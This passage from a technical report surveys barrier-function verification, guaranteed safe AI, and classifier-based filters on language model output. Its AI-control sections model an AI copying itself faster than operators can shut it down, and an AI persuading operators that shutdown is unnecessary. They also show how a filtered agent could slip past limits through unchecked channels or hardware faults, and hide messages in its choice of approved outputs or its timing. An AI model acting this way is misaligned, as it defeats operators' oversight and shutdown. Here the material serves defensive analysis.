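DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates the value function V. Training adjusts the network to better satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. The memory required depends on the size of the network, not the number of grid cells. Weekly and Bayen mention later versions that take changing conditions as extra inputs, and one that corrects a learned value function during operation by solving the equation on a small local grid.

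A learned value function is quick to evaluate but hard to certify. The network can nearly satisfy the equation that defines the value function at the sampled states and still violate it badly between them. Even if the violation were at most ε everywhere, the computed value could be wrong by up to εT over a horizon of T seconds.

Statistical testing is possible with any number of state variables. Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 random states that the network classifies as safe, simulates the controller from each, and sees no failure. The engineer can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such states lead to failure in the simulator. This is useful evidence, but the states that do lead to failure might include those where the machine spends most of its time, and an adversarial pilot could look for states that cause failure.

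Other methods use Hopf formulas to calculate V at one state at a time, which requires neither a grid nor training. For nonlinear systems, recent versions replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and treat the error as a disturbance chosen by an opponent. The resulting guarantees hold in high dimensions but are conservative.

### Training a neural CBF

A neural CBF is a neural network that serves as the function h. It can represent complicated shapes and does not require polynomial dynamics. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, train theirs on random states by minimising a weighted sum of penalties. Let s(z) be a smooth version of max(0, z), and let δ and δ′ be small positive margins. The main penalties are

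- s(δ − h(x)), averaged over samples in the constraint set,
- s(h(x) + δ′), averaged over samples that violate the limit,
- s(−(max over u of dh/dt + αh)), averaged over samples in the constraint set.

Another term puts extra weight on the forbidden samples where h is largest. Training begins with the terms that separate permitted states from forbidden ones, then gradually adds the CBF condition. If h is 0.3 at some sample, α is 1, and the best input gives dh/dt = −0.5, the condition falls short by 0.2 and the penalty is roughly that size.

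The penalties conflict. The first rewards a positive h at every permitted state, including one where a car is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, too fast to stop in time. The third has to push h below zero in that state. Training produces a compromise, and the resulting h still has to be verified.

### Checking a neural CBF

One option is the counterexample search described earlier, in which a satisfiability solver searches for a state where the candidate fails. For a neural CBF, the solver has to work with the network's exact formula, which becomes very slow as networks grow.

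Bound propagation uses simpler formulas, enclosing the response curve of each unit in the network between two straight lines over a small region of states. Carrying these lines through the layers gives linear lower and upper bounds on h. Vertovec and colleagues extend the method to the gradient of h and combine the results with bounds on f and g. Their regions are triangles or the equivalent in higher dimensions, and a linear function on such a region is smallest at a corner, so the program needs to check only the corners. If the lower bound satisfies the condition, the whole region passes. If the upper bound shows a violation, the CBF is invalid. Otherwise the bounds are too loose, and the program splits the region in two and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound.

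The number of pieces a proof needs depends on the number of variables and on the margin by which the condition holds. Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is nonnegative for x between 0 and 1 by bounding x² and −x separately. On the whole interval, the lower bound is 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to prove this. The true minimum is 0.05, at x = 0.5, and the bounds there become good enough once the pieces are at most 0.05 wide, so 20 equal pieces are enough. If the constant were 0.255, the minimum would be 0.005 and the proof would need 200 pieces. When several variables all need the same resolution, three variables with the larger margin need 20³ = 8,000 pieces, while two with the smaller margin need 200² = 40,000. Splitting only where necessary reduces these numbers, but a certificate that barely satisfies its conditions still takes a lot of computation to check.

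Vertovec and colleagues verified neural CBFs for six systems with two to four state variables. The fastest proof took 1.7 seconds and examined 1,432 regions. The slowest took 36 minutes and examined three million, although both networks had two layers of 64 units. They also ran dReal, a satisfiability solver, on the four systems without a control input. dReal took 635 seconds on the problem their method solved in 1.7 seconds, and it ran out of time on two others.

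Some methods verify the certificate during training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) evaluates the penalties on whole sets of states instead of samples. It bounds the network's output over each set conservatively, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid without a separate check. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on most of its benchmarks, especially those with many variables or non-polynomial dynamics. Training may still fail to reach zero loss, in which case the result is inconclusive.

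### Certificates from language models

A language model can also propose the certificate as an ordinary formula. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggests a function and, where necessary, a controller. Satisfiability solvers then try to prove each condition, and harder conditions go to Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The language model writes the Lean proof but cannot change the statement to be proved. Failed attempts and counterexamples go back to the model, which may propose up to five certificates.

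The test set contains 105 systems, 25 of which have five or more state variables, and its tasks cover both stability and safety. The new tool found and proved certificates for 81 of the systems, including 45 of the 54 safety problems. A successful run took about eight minutes on average. Existing tools supported 51 of the systems and verified 19 of them under their own conditions, which were sometimes relaxed. The new tool verified 40 of the same 51 without relaxing the conditions.

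One of the safety problems has only two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁, dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

The state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with the controller u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). The solvers handled three of the four conditions easily. The fourth, that h increases on the circle h = 0, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. A short Lean proof succeeded on the third attempt. On the circle, the controller contributes at least 1 to dh/dt, the terms containing x₁x₂ subtract at most 0.7, and the cosine term is never negative because 1 + cos x₁ is never negative. So dh/dt is at least 0.3.

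In the wider results, the kind of formula was also a serious obstacle, even when the solvers were given a certificate. With up to 15 minutes per condition, the solvers alone verified all 41 successful certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial systems.

### Large systems that are easy and small ones that are hard

The number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Consider a road divided into any number of sections, where the traffic density xᵢ in section i changes at each step according to

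xᵢ(next) = 0.9xᵢ + 0.05xᵢ₋₁ + 0.2.

Every density starts between 0 and 5, and the density entering the first section is never above 5. More traffic now never leads to less traffic later, so the worst case is a density of 5 everywhere. In that case, the next density is 4.5 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 4.95, which is below 5. This one calculation proves that no section ever exceeds 5, and so none reaches the limit of 40, whether the road has two sections or a million.

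A system that preserves order in this way is called monotone. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use this property to learn certificates for much less obvious cases. They prove that a monotone system that moves in steps and becomes unsafe when some quantity is too high is safe if and only if it has a certificate that is also monotone. Their method divides the state space into boxes and trains a monotone neural network, checking only the lowest and highest corners of each box to cover all the states inside. If the training loss reaches zero, the certificate is proved valid.

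The table gives the largest system of each kind that they certified. The oscillator network appears to be the largest system of any kind with a verified learned certificate.

| System | State variables | What the certificate proves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | A learned controller keeps every angle at or below π/8 if all start at or below π/16 | 13 minutes |
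| Populations of interacting species | 2,000 | No population exceeds 0.5 if all start at or below 0.4 | 1 minute |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | No density exceeds 40 for any permitted inflow if all start at or below 5 | 9 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | No site's occupancy exceeds 0.9 if all start at or below 0.2 | 3.9 hours |

General-purpose methods did far worse on the same kinds of problem. FOSSIL found a certificate for a population model with two species in 47.5 seconds, but with three species it had not finished after 12 hours. The monotone method took 10 seconds for 100 species.

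The large numbers call for caution because every oscillator in the network has its own control input, which makes the network much easier to control than a machine with many variables and few actuators. The method also assumes, without checking, that the system is monotone. Alavi and colleagues argue that this assumption loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one that tracks upper and lower bounds on each variable. But those bounds can be too loose to be useful. For the spring with friction from an earlier section, the upper bound on velocity depends on the lower bound on displacement, and the lower bound on velocity depends on the upper bound on displacement. If both variables start with an uncertainty of 1, the bounds on displacement are more than 500 apart after ten seconds, even though the real spring has almost stopped. The simple certificate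 x₁² + x₂² − 4 works for the same spring because it bounds both variables together.

Systems with few state variables can also be hard to certify. In a traffic model with only two variables, Alavi and colleagues needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate covered just one step ahead. Vertovec and colleagues mention a two-variable system for which no one has reported finding a polynomial barrier of degree below 6 with the usual semidefinite searches. For stability, Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Jun Liu and Maxwell Fitzsimmons, who found a stable two-variable polynomial system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A sum-of-squares search for one therefore fails at every degree, regardless of computing power.

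Schilling, in *To safe AI control systems in three steps*, notes that it is undecidable whether a nonlinear system reaches a goal while avoiding errors, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such system. A standard argument shows that safety without a time limit is also undecidable, even for systems that move in steps and have only two state variables.

Two state variables are enough to represent a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The symbols to the left of the machine's current position become the digits of one decimal fraction, and the remaining symbols become the digits of another. A whole number added to one of the fractions records the machine's internal state. When the machine moves along the tape, one fraction loses its first digit and the other gains one, which amounts to multiplying or dividing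 by ten and adding a constant. Each step is therefore a linear formula, and the leading digits determine which formula applies. If a state counts as unsafe when it represents a halted machine, the system is safe exactly when the program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

The result concerns whole classes of systems, so it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. The construction also stores information in digits arbitrarily far after the decimal point, which the slightest disturbance would destroy. If a system is robustly safe, its dynamics are polynomial, and polynomial inequalities describe the bounded sets involved, then Ratschan's converse theorem guarantees a certificate, and some polynomial approximates it closely enough to be valid too. A computer could eventually find a certificate by checking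 each polynomial with rational coefficients exactly, one after another, but there is no general bound on how long that would take.

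## Which AI safety properties can be written as invariant sets

The limits in the preceding sections concern quantities that engineers know how to measure, such as distance, altitude and traffic density. Many properties people want from AI systems have no such quantity. Before looking for a barrier function, someone has to define the state and the forbidden states.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most general framework for specifying AI safety properties formally is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes it as a family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of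 failure.

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI system observes. The probabilities describe randomness, while the set covers what the modeller doesn't know, much like the disturbance set W of a robust barrier function. A model of a road might give the brakes a one-in-a-million chance of failing but let other drivers do anything physically possible, without assigning probabilities to their actions. The specification assigns each combination of AI policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system passes if the number falls in an agreed range.

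The methods in this report are a special case of proving that a system meets a specification under a world model. The dynamics are the world model, the requirement to stay in a safe set is the specification, and a barrier function is the proof certificate. Strictly speaking, people choose only the constraint set, and constructing the proof determines the safe set inside it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Most of the invariant sets described so far are at level 3 because they are handwritten formal limits on one tractable property.

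### The ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that builds tools for this approach. ARIA's *Funded projects* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within verified limits, with a backup policy for when verification fails. Dalrymple listed barrier certificates among the proofs it might use. Early applications might have included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. A successful demonstration was meant to help countries agree to use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

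The programme changed direction in late 2025. It had set aside £18 million for a team to train specialised AI models, but commercial models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the money, and the agency cancelled the competition. ARIA (2026) announced that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann.

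In May 2026, Ammann published a new version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis. It moves the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The thesis still includes barrier methods, listing barrier functions among its classical certificates and control barrier functions among its neural ones (although these need not be neural networks). For physical systems such as power grids, it describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and the proof has to cover all three together.

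### A test for expressibility

A designer can write a property as an invariant set, and enforce it with a filter, if four things are available:

- a state that someone can measure or estimate while the system runs,
- a margin function that gives the distance of that state from the limit,
- dynamics that bound what each action can do to the state,
- enough control authority to keep the state within the limit.

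A safety property needs a defined state and margin function before anyone can try to prove that a system satisfies it. Without a model of the system's dynamics and enough control authority, an operator can state the limit and detect violations but may be unable to prevent them. Three properties that people might want from an AI system differ in how well they meet these requirements.

### A spending limit

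Suppose an AI agent manages a bank account that it must never overdraw. The account holds £500 and has no income, and the agent has signed a contract that costs £200 a day and takes three days to cancel. The agent has not broken the limit, but it can no longer avoid breaking it, like the car that is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. Even if it cancels today, it must pay £600, which overdraws the account by £100.

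The balance alone is not enough for the state, just as distance was not enough for the car. The state also needs the daily price p of each contract and the number of days m for which the agent would still have to pay if it cancelled now. The barrier function is then

h = balance − the sum of p × m over all contracts,

which is 500 − 3 × 200 = −100 in the example. While a contract runs, each day's payment lowers h by p. After cancellation, the balance and the remaining obligation fall together, so h stays the same.

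An agent that starts with £1,000 can therefore sign the contract safely, which lowers h from 1,000 to 400. After two days it has £600 left and h is zero, so it must cancel. The last three payments then take the balance to zero. A filter that checked only the balance would let the contract run for another day, after which the agent would have £400 and owe £600.

This property passes all four parts of the test. The bank and the contracts supply the state and the dynamics, and the filter has control authority because it can refuse new contracts and cancel old ones. If a supplier may raise its price by 10% during the notice period, the filter can reserve £660 instead of £600. No reserve is large enough to cover a service that charges by use with no cap, so the filter has to refuse such contracts or require a cap.

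### Shutting the system down

"Operators can always shut the system down" requires the state to remain in the capture basin of "off", the set of states from which the operators can still turn the system off. This is an ordinary invariance requirement once someone has modelled the operators, the system's copies and the delays.

As a toy model, suppose an AI system can copy itself, so that the number of copies N grows at a rate of 20% an hour. The operators can stop up to 10 copies an hour:

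dN/dt = 0.2N − 10u, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The operators can eventually stop every copy only if there are fewer than 50, because at 50 the system makes new copies as fast as they can stop them. Starting from 40 copies, a complete shutdown takes about eight hours. If the operators need five hours to notice a problem, the number of copies grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time, so there must be no more than 18 when the problem starts. A suitable margin function is the deadline for a complete shutdown minus the time a shutdown would take.

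In this model, the operators are the controller and the AI system is the disturbance. The proof fails if the system can copy itself faster than the assumed rate, or if it can run copies that the operators cannot find. The model also assumes that the operators will act. If the system persuades them that a shutdown is unnecessary, the property still holds because they can shut it down, but it no longer serves its purpose. To exclude this case, the model would have to include how the system's messages affect the operators' judgement.

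A narrower requirement avoids much of the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues list hardware with a provable time limit as a task that does not need complex specifications. If each chip stops unless an operator renews its licence every 24 hours, the state is the time left on each licence. The operators can stop every copy on these chips by letting the licences expire, without having to find the copies or outpace their growth. The guarantee does not cover copies on other chips.

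Being off can also be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose controller shuts down while the car is moving. In such cases, the target should be a safe resting state that a backup system can reach.

### Harmful advice

"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to write as an invariant set. Dalrymple and colleagues use it as an example of a difficult specification, because whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. A recommended dose of a painkiller may be fine for one reader and dangerous for another who takes a different medicine. The state would have to include the reader's health and how they will use the answer. One could instead require the AI system never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model.

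There is also no agreed margin function. People disagree about whether someone has been harmed in borderline cases, such as when a reader follows advice to leave a secure job and later regrets it, so they cannot agree on how far a reply is from the boundary of harm. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes the same problem with misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

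A developer can apply a barrier condition to a measurable proxy, such as a classifier's score for each reply, but any proof then applies only to the score. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal situations and stop doing so once a system optimises against it (Goodhart's law). The framework's supporters do not claim to have solved this problem. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

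| Requirement | Never overdraw the account | Operators can always shut the system down | Never give harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Balance and contracts | Only if operators can find every copy | Would include the reader's circumstances |
| Margin function | Money left after cancelling everything | Time to spare before the deadline | None agreed |
| Dynamics | Contract terms | Needs limits on copying and a model of the operators | Needs a model of how people act on advice |
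| Control authority | Refuse or cancel contracts | Depends on the hardware and on delays | Can withhold a reply but not undo its effects |

### What a set of states leaves out

Invariant sets cannot express liveness properties such as "answer every customer eventually". Adding a deadline turns this example into a safety property, and "answer every customer within 24 hours" can be written as an invariant set once the state includes a clock.

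Many other properties can be written as invariant sets if the state includes some history. Suppose an agent must not email anyone outside the company after it has read a confidential file. The state then needs one extra bit that records whether the agent has read the file. For a limit of three purchases in any hour, the state must include the times of the last three purchases. This works whenever the whole violation occurs within a single run, but each addition enlarges the state.

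Some properties compare different runs, so they cannot be checked from a record of one run. Suppose an assistant knows whether a company is planning redundancies, and an outsider asks when the next staff meeting is. If the assistant says Tuesday when redundancies are planned and Thursday when they are not, anyone who knows the pattern can infer the secret from the answer, even though either answer is harmless by itself. Computer scientists call these properties hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues include them among the specifications they want to support.

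A verifier can sometimes reduce a secrecy property to invariance by modelling two copies of the assistant. The copies receive the same questions but have different secrets, and their answers must always match. This doubles the number of state variables. The method works better as a proof before deployment than as a runtime filter, because a filter has access to only one real conversation and would have to simulate the other.

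Harm can also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues offer, as a starting point, a definition in which every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 and the context sets a default utility. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default for a patient is 0.8 and a treatment leaves the patient at 0.5. The treatment caused harm if another treatment would have led to 0.7, but not if every alternative would have led to 0.4. The patient ends in the same state in both cases, and even a complete medical history would not show whether the treatment caused harm, because the other treatments never took place.

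Ammann's thesis gives a similar example of a specification, a limit on how much more likely a harmful outcome may be than if the AI system did nothing. A world model can represent this by tracking a second, simulated state in which the system did nothing, so that the comparison is an ordinary function of the two states. But no sensor can measure the simulated state, so the result depends entirely on the model. The designer also has to define "doing nothing", for example when the system is already steering a car.

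### Does a filter constrain a capable optimiser?

The proof that a safety filter works does not depend on who proposes the inputs, even if, like the F-16 pilots, they are trying to break the limits. This makes filters attractive for AI systems that people do not trust. The argument for using them has four premises:

- The filter keeps the modelled state in the safe set, whatever inputs the AI system proposes.
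- The AI system affects the world only through those inputs.
- The model's bounds hold in every state that the system can bring about.
- The limit covers the harm that people want to prevent.

If all four premises are true, intelligence does not help the system cause that harm. A valid barrier function proves the first. The other three are claims about the real world, and a capable optimiser may find situations where they are false.

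An agent may be able to act in ways that the filter does not check. The spending agent might be unable to sign a contract through its payment system but able to place an order by email. The company would then owe money even though the filter never received a payment request. Routing email through the filter closes this gap, but only if someone has thought to do it. Hardware can create gaps too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. Each access is permitted, but a proof about the software normally assumes that memory keeps its contents. Steve Omohundro, a coauthor of the framework, accepts this point in a comment on Ammann's reply. He writes that proofs about software are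 enough against an adversary who can use only the designed digital channels, but that guarding against physical attacks requires a model of the device.

Even an approved output can carry a hidden message. If the verifier would accept any of 1,024 schedules for a power grid, the AI system can convey ten bits of information by choosing among them. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit each time. Another commenter notes that its response time could also carry information. The bits add up over repeated use, and many useful tasks have more than one good solution.

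**Errors in the model.** If a bound holds for every permitted disturbance, searching among those disturbances does not help the optimiser. A bound that holds only with high probability protects less, because the optimiser can search for the rare states where it fails. This can happen without hostile intent, as in the earlier example of a planner choosing among 100 manoeuvres.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising them. The system still pursues its task, however, and may do so at the expense of anything the specification omits. The F-16's filter similarly did not protect its airspeed.

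The argument is therefore strongest when an AI system has a few narrow outputs, such as a generator's power setting, and weakest when people read what it writes. Ammann's reply in support of the approach limits it to systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles, because such principles would give them ways to act that no existing model includes.

### Can anyone model the open world well enough?

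Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept the mathematics but doubt the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dickson's case is more detailed and rests on five claims.

Safety proofs apply to models of systems. The Perseverance Mars lander's software came with a guarantee against certain internal faults, but not against a defective transistor or a bad landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of Mars missions' failure risk to software. Ammann agrees that the guarantees apply to a model, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that nothing overheats. Robust barrier functions are based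 on this reasoning.

**The serious threats are too complex.** Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answers that one could model much less by comparing every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss another danger Dickson mentions, harmful DNA that someone inserts directly into cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Omohundro proposes a simpler option, a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences on an approved list. The model then has to describe only the machine, and a biosafety board decides what is harmful.

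**Nobody can measure the starting state.** Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a model doesn't need exact measurements if it allows for a range of starting states. The spring's certificate showed that this is correct, but the range has to be small enough for a proof to succeed.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that only superintelligent systems would help much with modelling and specification, if any did. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write models much sooner.

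A safety proof covers a design, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether a particular machine matches that design. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but the buyer would then have to trust the hardware and whoever inspected it.

The main disagreement is whether a model of the open world can cover everything that might actually happen and still be restrictive enough to be useful. If the model puts no limits on what people might do, the safe set may be empty. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration.

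Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. They first argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them true. They also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. However, an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The attacker's model may also be a neural network that no human can audit.

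They also suggest including the chance of a modelling error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is about 0.37. At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. Keeping the guarantee at 99% over that period would require an ε of about one in a million. The true probability of safety may be much higher, because many modelling errors do no harm. But the formula holds only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier error. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the best provable lower bound is 1 − nε, which is zero here.

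Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps is about 99%, but over a hundred such periods in a row it falls to 37% unless each check uses new information to reduce the chance of error. The value of ε must also come from outside the formula. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible.

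A runtime monitor can supply some of the missing information by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes updating the model and its guarantees continuously. For example, a warehouse robot's model might predict that a shortcut the robot has seldom used is safe, but forklifts the robot has never observed drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of model error often assume the robot has already explored the whole environment or that its data will not change.

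If the monitor detects a problem, a backup controller can take over. Ammann describes a design that checks only whether the next two steps leave the system in a state from which the backup controller can recover. The model then only has to predict what can happen during those steps and the recovery, not what the AI system will do in the long run. The guarantee depends on the model being correct, and the monitor tests whether it is, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in saying that monitoring would be pointless if one really believed the guarantee. A more serious difficulty is that the monitor may detect a problem too late, or the backup may depend on the same mistaken assumption. If a car's monitor detects ice only when the car starts to brake, there may be no safe manoeuvre left. It is also unclear what a backup controller could do after an agent has published something false to a million readers.

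Much of the disagreement disappears for closed, well-understood systems. Dalrymple's original thesis already restricted early applications to domains that scientists understand and where small changes in starting conditions do not make outcomes unpredictable. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite such domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. That is a smaller aim than proving a general AI system safe.

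Software is the clearest case where the smaller aim has become practical. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This overturns the assumption that such proofs need years of expert work, but it does not settle Dickson's claim about modelling. For compiled code, the state is the contents of memory and the processor's registers, and the processor's manual describes the dynamics, but no manual describes how people respond to what an AI system tells them.

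## Barrier conditions on language model text generation

There is no agreed margin function for harmful text, but several groups have applied barrier conditions to language models by using a classifier instead. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to score text for a property such as toxicity. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) says these methods treat alignment as a safety enforcement problem, with the neural network as the system being controlled. The methods differ in what they take as the state and what they can change.

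### Choosing the next token

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling program picks a token and adds it to the text. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) proposed filtering these probabilities with a barrier condition. Their *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a fuller version.

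The state x is the text so far, the input is the next token t, and the dynamics add t to the end of x. This model is exact, which is rare in control. In their experiments, the two researchers aim to keep the text positive. They use a sentiment classifier that gives the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral or negative, and define h as the positive probability minus the larger of the other two. A text with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore has h = 0.3.

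A token passes the filter if

h(x with t added) ≥ r·h(x), with 0 ≤ r ≤ 1.

This is the earlier discrete-time condition with r = 1 − γ. The filter sets the probability of every failing token to zero and rescales the rest. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first one fails, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change to the distribution, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, that rules out failing tokens.

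If h starts nonnegative and some token satisfies the barrier condition at every step, h stays nonnegative. The two researchers do not prove that such a token always exists, so h is, strictly speaking, only a candidate CBF. A large vocabulary usually contains such a token, but it may not fit the sentence. With r = 1, h can never decrease, and a text generated under this setting began "I agree with you on" and ended in a string of hashtags.

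The filter was tested on Llama 3 8B with 50 openings from Reddit posts. Each opening was positive, but the classifier had scored the unfiltered model's continuation as not positive. GPT-5-mini, a separate language model, then rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Positiveness | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
| r = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.141 |
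| r = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| r = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 |

The filter keeps the classifier's score nonnegative at every token, yet GPT-5-mini rated most of the filtered texts as only slightly more positive than the unfiltered ones. The limit on how fast h may fall also seems to add little. With r = 0, the filter blocks only tokens that would make h negative, and this worked about as well as r = 0.4 or 0.8.

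The classifier also learned from complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. The filter may therefore block a sentence like "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" before it reaches the compliment. To address this, a second version generates several tokens at once and checks h only at the end of each block. With blocks of three tokens and two candidates per block, 0% of its texts were non-positive, compared with 30% for a method that picks the higher-scoring candidate. The filter discards blocks that fail, which largely guarantees this result. Three tokens are also too few for the example sentence, because its first three words are the insult.

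### Steering the first token

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, intervene earlier, while the model is still computing the next token. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and pass these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens (attention), then transforms each vector separately (the feedforward step). After the final layer, the last token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

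The three researchers treat depth in the network as time and replace the layers with a differential equation. The state is the list of all vectors at a given depth. The input controls how an extra token placed before the prompt changes from layer to layer. The function h is a toxicity threshold minus the classifier's score for the text with the predicted next token added. That token depends on the last vector.

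Moving the first vector changes the last vector's velocity through attention, but not its position directly. So h has relative degree two, like the car's distance from the wall, and the proof uses the second-order condition described earlier. The proof requires that the first vector can push the last one in every direction, and that the classifier's gradient is nonzero on and outside the boundary of the safe set.

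Silvestre and colleagues prove that the first requirement holds for almost every choice of the network's attention parameters. The requirement holds if the matrix describing how the last vector's velocity responds to the first vector has a nonzero determinant. This determinant is an analytic function of the parameters and is nonzero for one simple choice of them, so it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore satisfy the requirement with probability one.

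This argument applies to one state and depth at a time. Suppose that at each state x between 0 and 1, only the parameter value w = x fails. Every value of w between 0 and 1 then fails at some state. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires checking the actual parameters over the whole region where the guarantee should apply.

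The theorem also sets no limit on the input. The first token's effect is multiplied by the attention the last token gives it, so if that attention falls from 10% to 1% and nothing else changes, the same correction needs ten times the input. Silvestre and colleagues leave controller design to others and report no experiments. Their trajectory covers one pass through the network, which produces one token. The next pass starts from a longer text, and the theorem does not show that this new starting state is safe.

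### Adding a strict margin

The barrier condition keeps the toxicity score at or below the threshold, but allows it to come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues extend the same transformer model so that h must stay above a chosen margin ε. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

V = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows to infinity as h falls towards ε. The filter also has a target h_c above ε, and makes V decay towards its value at the target. In the model, h then never falls below h_c or its starting value, whichever is lower.

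The simulations use ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and a decay rate of 2. At h = 0.2, these settings require h to rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time, whereas an ordinary CBF would let it fall. At h = 0.4, h may fall by up to 0.28 per unit of time. The guarantee applies to a prompt that starts below the target only if the prompt is already improving at the required rate.

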